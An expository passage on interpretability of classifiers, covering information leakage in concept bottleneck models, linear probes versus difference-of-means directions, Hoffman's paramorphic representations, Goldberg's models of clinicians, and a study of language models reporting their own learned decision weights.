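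In another experiment, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent quantities were above zero. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model concepts for only two of them. With perfect knowledge of those two, a classifier can rank a random positive case above a random negative one with probability 0.875, counting ties as half. The bottleneck model, trained on the concepts and the outcome together, reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also contained information about the third quantity. In these experiments, the apparent importance of the concepts differed from their importance in the true rule, so an expert who compared the two would have been checking the wrong thing.

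Newer models have the same problem on photographs. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared *soft* models, which pass on graded concept scores, with *hard* ones, which pass on only yes or no. The table gives the accuracy range for three models of each type.

| Photographs | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
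| Animals and objects (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Animals and objects (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts, such as body parts, for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concepts was right about 12% of the time, so most of the soft models' accuracy must have come from information in the scores other than the concepts. Yet all the models identified the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy, so checking that figure alone would not have revealed the problem. On the bird photographs, where the concepts describe the classes much better, switching to hard concepts reduced accuracy by almost nothing.

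### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the outcome:

leakage of concept j = I(predicted cⱼ, y) / H(y) − I(true cⱼ, y) / H(y), or zero if that is negative

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y, and I is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. In the cancer example, knowing the true grade removes 38% of the uncertainty about who needs the drug, and knowing the network's grade score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

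Parisini and colleagues also compared two soft models that had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task for a set of computer-drawn shapes. They replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should not reduce accuracy if the scores mean what they are supposed to. One model stayed as accurate as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The only difference between the models was that the second one's training had put a tenth as much emphasis on getting the concepts right.

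A model can also have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the outcome. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a model called ECBM had a score of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck, but only because ECBM predicts the outcome from the image instead. An expert's approval of ECBM's concepts would therefore reveal little about its predictions.

Two other tests are easier to understand. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information. If predictions depend on the meaning of the concepts, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one linear classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the outcome and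 another on the predicted values of the same concepts. If the classifier trained on predicted values does much better, those values are leaking extra information about the outcome.

### Remedies for leakage

Hard concepts are the most direct remedy for leakage. Parisini and colleagues consider a model free of leakage if its network learns the concepts separately from the task and passes on only yes or no for each one. In the cancer example, grade scores of 0 and 0.4 would both become "low grade", so the layer could no longer infer the spread from them. Its predictions would be right for only 75% of patients, but developers could tell from this loss that a concept was missing. They could then add "spread" to the list and get a separate weight for it, if it can be detected in the images.

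Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard concepts aren't a complete solution, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe a lot about an image. This isn't leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition, since the true values would carry the same information. But it is still a problem for anyone reading the weights, because a classifier can be accurate with concepts unrelated to the subject.

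Developers who want to keep soft scores can put more emphasis on the concepts during training. When both parts of a model are trained together, the training minimises

λ × error on the concepts + error on the task

Parisini and colleagues found that a larger λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and that the models often failed to learn the task properly when λ was above about 10. Leakage also increased when the concept list was incomplete or when the final layer had the wrong form, for example a linear layer when two concepts matter only in combination.

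Other remedies from 2026 tie each concept to a place in the image. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* trains its network on outlines of the relevant regions as well as on labels. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows users which part of a medical image each concept score came from, and reports about the same accuracy as standard bottlenecks. By one method of tracing the scores, Alshami and colleagues found that only about 5% of the evidence for a concept in Pascal-Part came from the part of the image it named. Even the right location doesn't rule out leakage, because a score for "curved beak" could come entirely from the beak and still carry other details that identify the species.

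### Attributes labelled by a language model

A language model can supply attributes for a linear classifier by labelling text. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 sort sentences from other models' solutions to mathematics problems into eight kinds of step, such as exploring, monitoring progress and verifying. GPT-5's labels matched human labels on 86% of a test set. They then used a lasso logistic regression to predict whether each of 500 solutions was correct. The attributes were the solution's length, the share of each kind of step and how often one kind followed another.

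The share of exploring had the most negative weight, −0.54, and moving from exploring to monitoring had the most positive, +0.41. Verifying had a positive weight overall (+0.21), but moving directly from exploring to verifying had a negative one (−0.45). Li and colleagues suggest that this move comes too early, before the model has settled on an idea.

That explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues offered it only after seeing the weight. The lasso was also fitted to 500 solutions with about 75 attributes, many of them necessarily correlated, so it might choose different attributes in another sample. Problem difficulty wasn't one of the attributes. If models explore more on hard problems and also get more of them wrong, exploring would have a negative weight even if it helped. Li and colleagues call the weights associations, but they also suggest that training models to follow the successful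 patterns might improve their reasoning, which would require the weights to be causal.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier whose attributes are a network's *activations*, the numbers that its units pass from one layer to the next. Researchers run the network on cases with known labels, record the activations in one layer and fit a classifier to predict the labels from them, without changing the network. Houghton and colleagues' classifiers for the word "up" were linear probes. A probe can be fitted to a network that wasn't trained to represent the concept, which may make the concept harder to predict. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that bottlenecks predicted their concepts with less error than probes of ordinary networks did.

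Experts can't check a probe's weights one by one, because the activations have no names. They can only test whether the layer contains information about the concept, by measuring the probe's accuracy on new cases. Accuracy on the training cases doesn't show this, because with 4,000 activations and 300 sentences, a linear classifier can almost always separate the sentences perfectly, even with random labels.

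High accuracy on new cases still doesn't show that the network uses the information. A probe might detect from a layer's activations which hospital took an X-ray, while the network's diagnosis ignores this. To find out, researchers can change the activations and see whether the output changes. If the output is a weighted sum of the activations with weights u, moving the activations a distance t in a direction d (of length 1) changes the output by

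t × (u₁d₁ + … + uₘdₘ)

This is zero when the terms cancel, however well the direction separates the classes.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán needed this kind of test for an earlier version of their sheep model. That version applied attention to written descriptions of the signs of pain, and its attention maps looked reasonable. But removing a description changed the model's score by only about 0.0001. The description that received the most attention matched the predicted level of pain in 32.6% of facial regions, about what random guessing among three levels would give.

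### The probe's weights and the difference of means

Researchers can test either the direction of the probe's fitted weights or the direction of the difference between the two classes' average activations. These can be very different, as in Haufe and colleagues' example of two brain channels, if we treat the channels as two units in a network. The class averages differed by (3, 0), while the best weights were proportional to (1, 2). The difference of means points in the same direction as the activation pattern.

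The table shows what each direction is useful for. The last two columns give the change in output when the activations move a distance of 1, for two networks that use these units differently.

| Direction | Errors when used as a classifier | Change if the output is 2h₁ − h₂ | Change if the output is h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights, (1, 2) | 1.0% | 0 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 6.9% | 2 | 0 |

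The output 2h₁ − h₂ averages 6 higher in one class than in the other, so it carries information about the class. But moving the activations along the fitted weights doesn't change it, and a researcher who tested only that direction would conclude that the network ignored the class. The output h₂ has the same distribution in both classes but changes along the fitted weights, so the same test could lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that h₂ carries information about the class. Moving the activations along the difference of means gives the right answer for both outputs.

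The fitted weights are therefore better for detecting a class, and the difference of means is better for testing whether the network responds to it. Removing the fitted direction from the activations also leaves some information about the class, while removing the difference of means leaves only the second unit, which contains none.

But the difference of means includes everything that differs between the two sets of cases. If the true sentences in a dataset are longer than the false ones, moving the activations along this difference also changes any information they contain about length. Most networks also apply further nonlinear steps after that layer, so researchers have to run the network with the changed activations to learn the effect.

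### Hoffman's two formulas

Researchers can't easily change the activity in a doctor's brain, so judgment researchers have had to rely on regressions fitted to the doctor's decisions. Hoffman used two formulas to show why a regression that predicts these decisions well may not describe the doctor's reasoning. Suppose the first formula predicts someone's judgments from two positive numbers:

judgment = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

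The formula X + Y gives exactly the same answers, so nobody could tell from any set of judgments whether a person squared, multiplied and took roots or just added.

Hoffman called such a model a *paramorphic representation*, a term borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they have the same chemical formula, but their crystal structures differ. The formula is correct and useful for predicting chemical reactions, but it doesn't describe the crystal structure. Similarly, a regression can describe how judgments depend on the information without describing the steps in between.

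One of Hoffman's examples is a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist described an elaborate method in which extreme scores counted most and some scores mattered only in pairs. A model based on this description correlated with the ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. Hoffman remarked that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. By Hoffman's own argument, though, the better fit doesn't prove that the psychologist used a weighted sum, because a weighted sum can closely approximate many more complicated rules.

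### Why models of clinicians beat the clinicians

A model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the data on 29 clinicians and 861 psychiatric patients that Ganzach later reanalysed. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then compared the models' predictions with those diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model was more accurate than the clinician. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the clinicians.

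The result held for patients who weren't used to build the models. When Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model still won in 72% of comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same patient differently on another day, while a formula always gives the same answer. The argument can be written as two equations:

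model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

clinician's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ, Rₛ, G and C are all correlations. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum can predict the diagnoses, Rₛ measures how well one can predict the clinician's ratings, and G measures how closely those two weighted sums agree. C measures whether the two sums' prediction errors are related.

On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The clinician's accuracy is 77% of this, or 0.24, plus about 0.05 from the last term, for a total of 0.29. The positive C suggests that clinicians noticed something useful that was not in the formula, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this raised it.

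Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians removed much of the inconsistency without a model. The averaged ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a regression fitted to them did slightly worse, at 0.33. This supports Goldberg's explanation, because a model should have little advantage over a consistent judge.

A model that outperforms a clinician is therefore a poor description of that clinician in at least one respect, since it does better by leaving out some part of the clinician's judgment. Goldberg cites an earlier experiment that shows the same thing, in which a volunteer learned to judge shapes by a rule that the experimenters had deliberately made nonlinear. The volunteer's judgments correlated with the correct answers at 0.84, but a linear model of those judgments reached 0.89.

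### Language models that report their own weights

Experts often describe their own weights badly, but it is hard to tell whether the expert or the regression is wrong, because nobody knows the true weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, reduced this difficulty by choosing the weights themselves and giving them to language models. They used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

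Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of decision involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats, and a computer drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character always preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. They trained both language models on 5,000 examples, 50 per character, which included the choices but not the weights.

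The trained models then made 50 new choices for each character, and Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights by fitting a logistic regression to these choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without having them make a choice. They asked ten times for each character and averaged the answers. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and they couldn't look back at their choices.

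In a second experiment, they trained the models on correct reports of the weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. A third experiment used 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, so the choices reflected the models' existing assumptions about the characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The table shows the correlations.

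| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights with weights recovered from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Recovered weights with the models' reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Recovered weights with reports by the original, untrained models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Recovered weights with reports, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
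| New characters, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The untrained models' reports had almost no relation to the recovered weights, so general knowledge can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. Training in reporting clearly helped. In the second experiment, the 95% interval for the average improvement was 0.16 to 0.29. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people in a comparable task is about 0.80.

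The reports still contain many errors at a correlation of 0.54. If both sets of weights were normally distributed around zero, the reports would have the right sign for about 68% of attributes, compared with 50% by guessing. At a correlation of 0.74, they would have the right sign for about 77%.

### Regression weights as the standard for a self-report

Plunkett and colleagues judge the reports by the weights recovered from choices. The values of 0.84 and 0.87 support this approach, because regression approximately recovered weights that the researchers knew. Studies of doctors have no such check. The remaining gap could come from the models learning the targets imperfectly or from imprecise regressions, since each regression estimated five weights from only 50 choices.

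Random error in the regressions would make the reports look less accurate than they are. If GPT-4o had learned the target weights exactly, this error would account for the whole gap between the target and recovered weights. Even a perfect report would then correlate with the recovered weights at only 0.84, and the observed correlation of 0.54 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.54/0.84 = 0.64. The true correlation is probably between 0.54 and 0.64.

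The recovered weights describe the pattern in the choices, and Hoffman's argument applies to them as much as to a doctor's. A language model might store five numbers for Macbeth and calculate a weighted sum, or it might compare each new pair of flats with similar pairs from its training. Both methods could produce the same choices, and so the same regression weights. Plunkett and colleagues describe their results as evidence that language models can report "complex internal processes", but they measured those processes only through choices. An accurate report shows that the model can describe what its choices depend on, but not that the report is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

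Plunkett and colleagues also leave open how the models produce their reports. A model might examine its own workings, or learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes. In the second case, the reports and the choices could come from separate parts of the network, and changing one might not change the other.

The third experiment is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Nobody had set the weights for the new characters, so there were no targets to check the regressions against. The models' choices also may not have followed a weighted sum. Common sense could also produce agreement. If a model assumes that most people like large flats, it will choose large flats and report a positive weight for size, without any knowledge of how it chooses. The improvement to about 0.7 might partly reflect practice in expressing such assumptions as numbers.

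Regression weights are therefore a reasonable standard for judging a claim about behaviour, such as "ceiling height counts for more than floor area in these choices". Researchers can test that claim further by changing the ceiling height in new pairs of flats and counting how often the choice changes. To test a claim about the calculation inside the model, they would have to find where the network represents ceiling height, change the activations there and see whether the choices and the reports change as the claim predicts.
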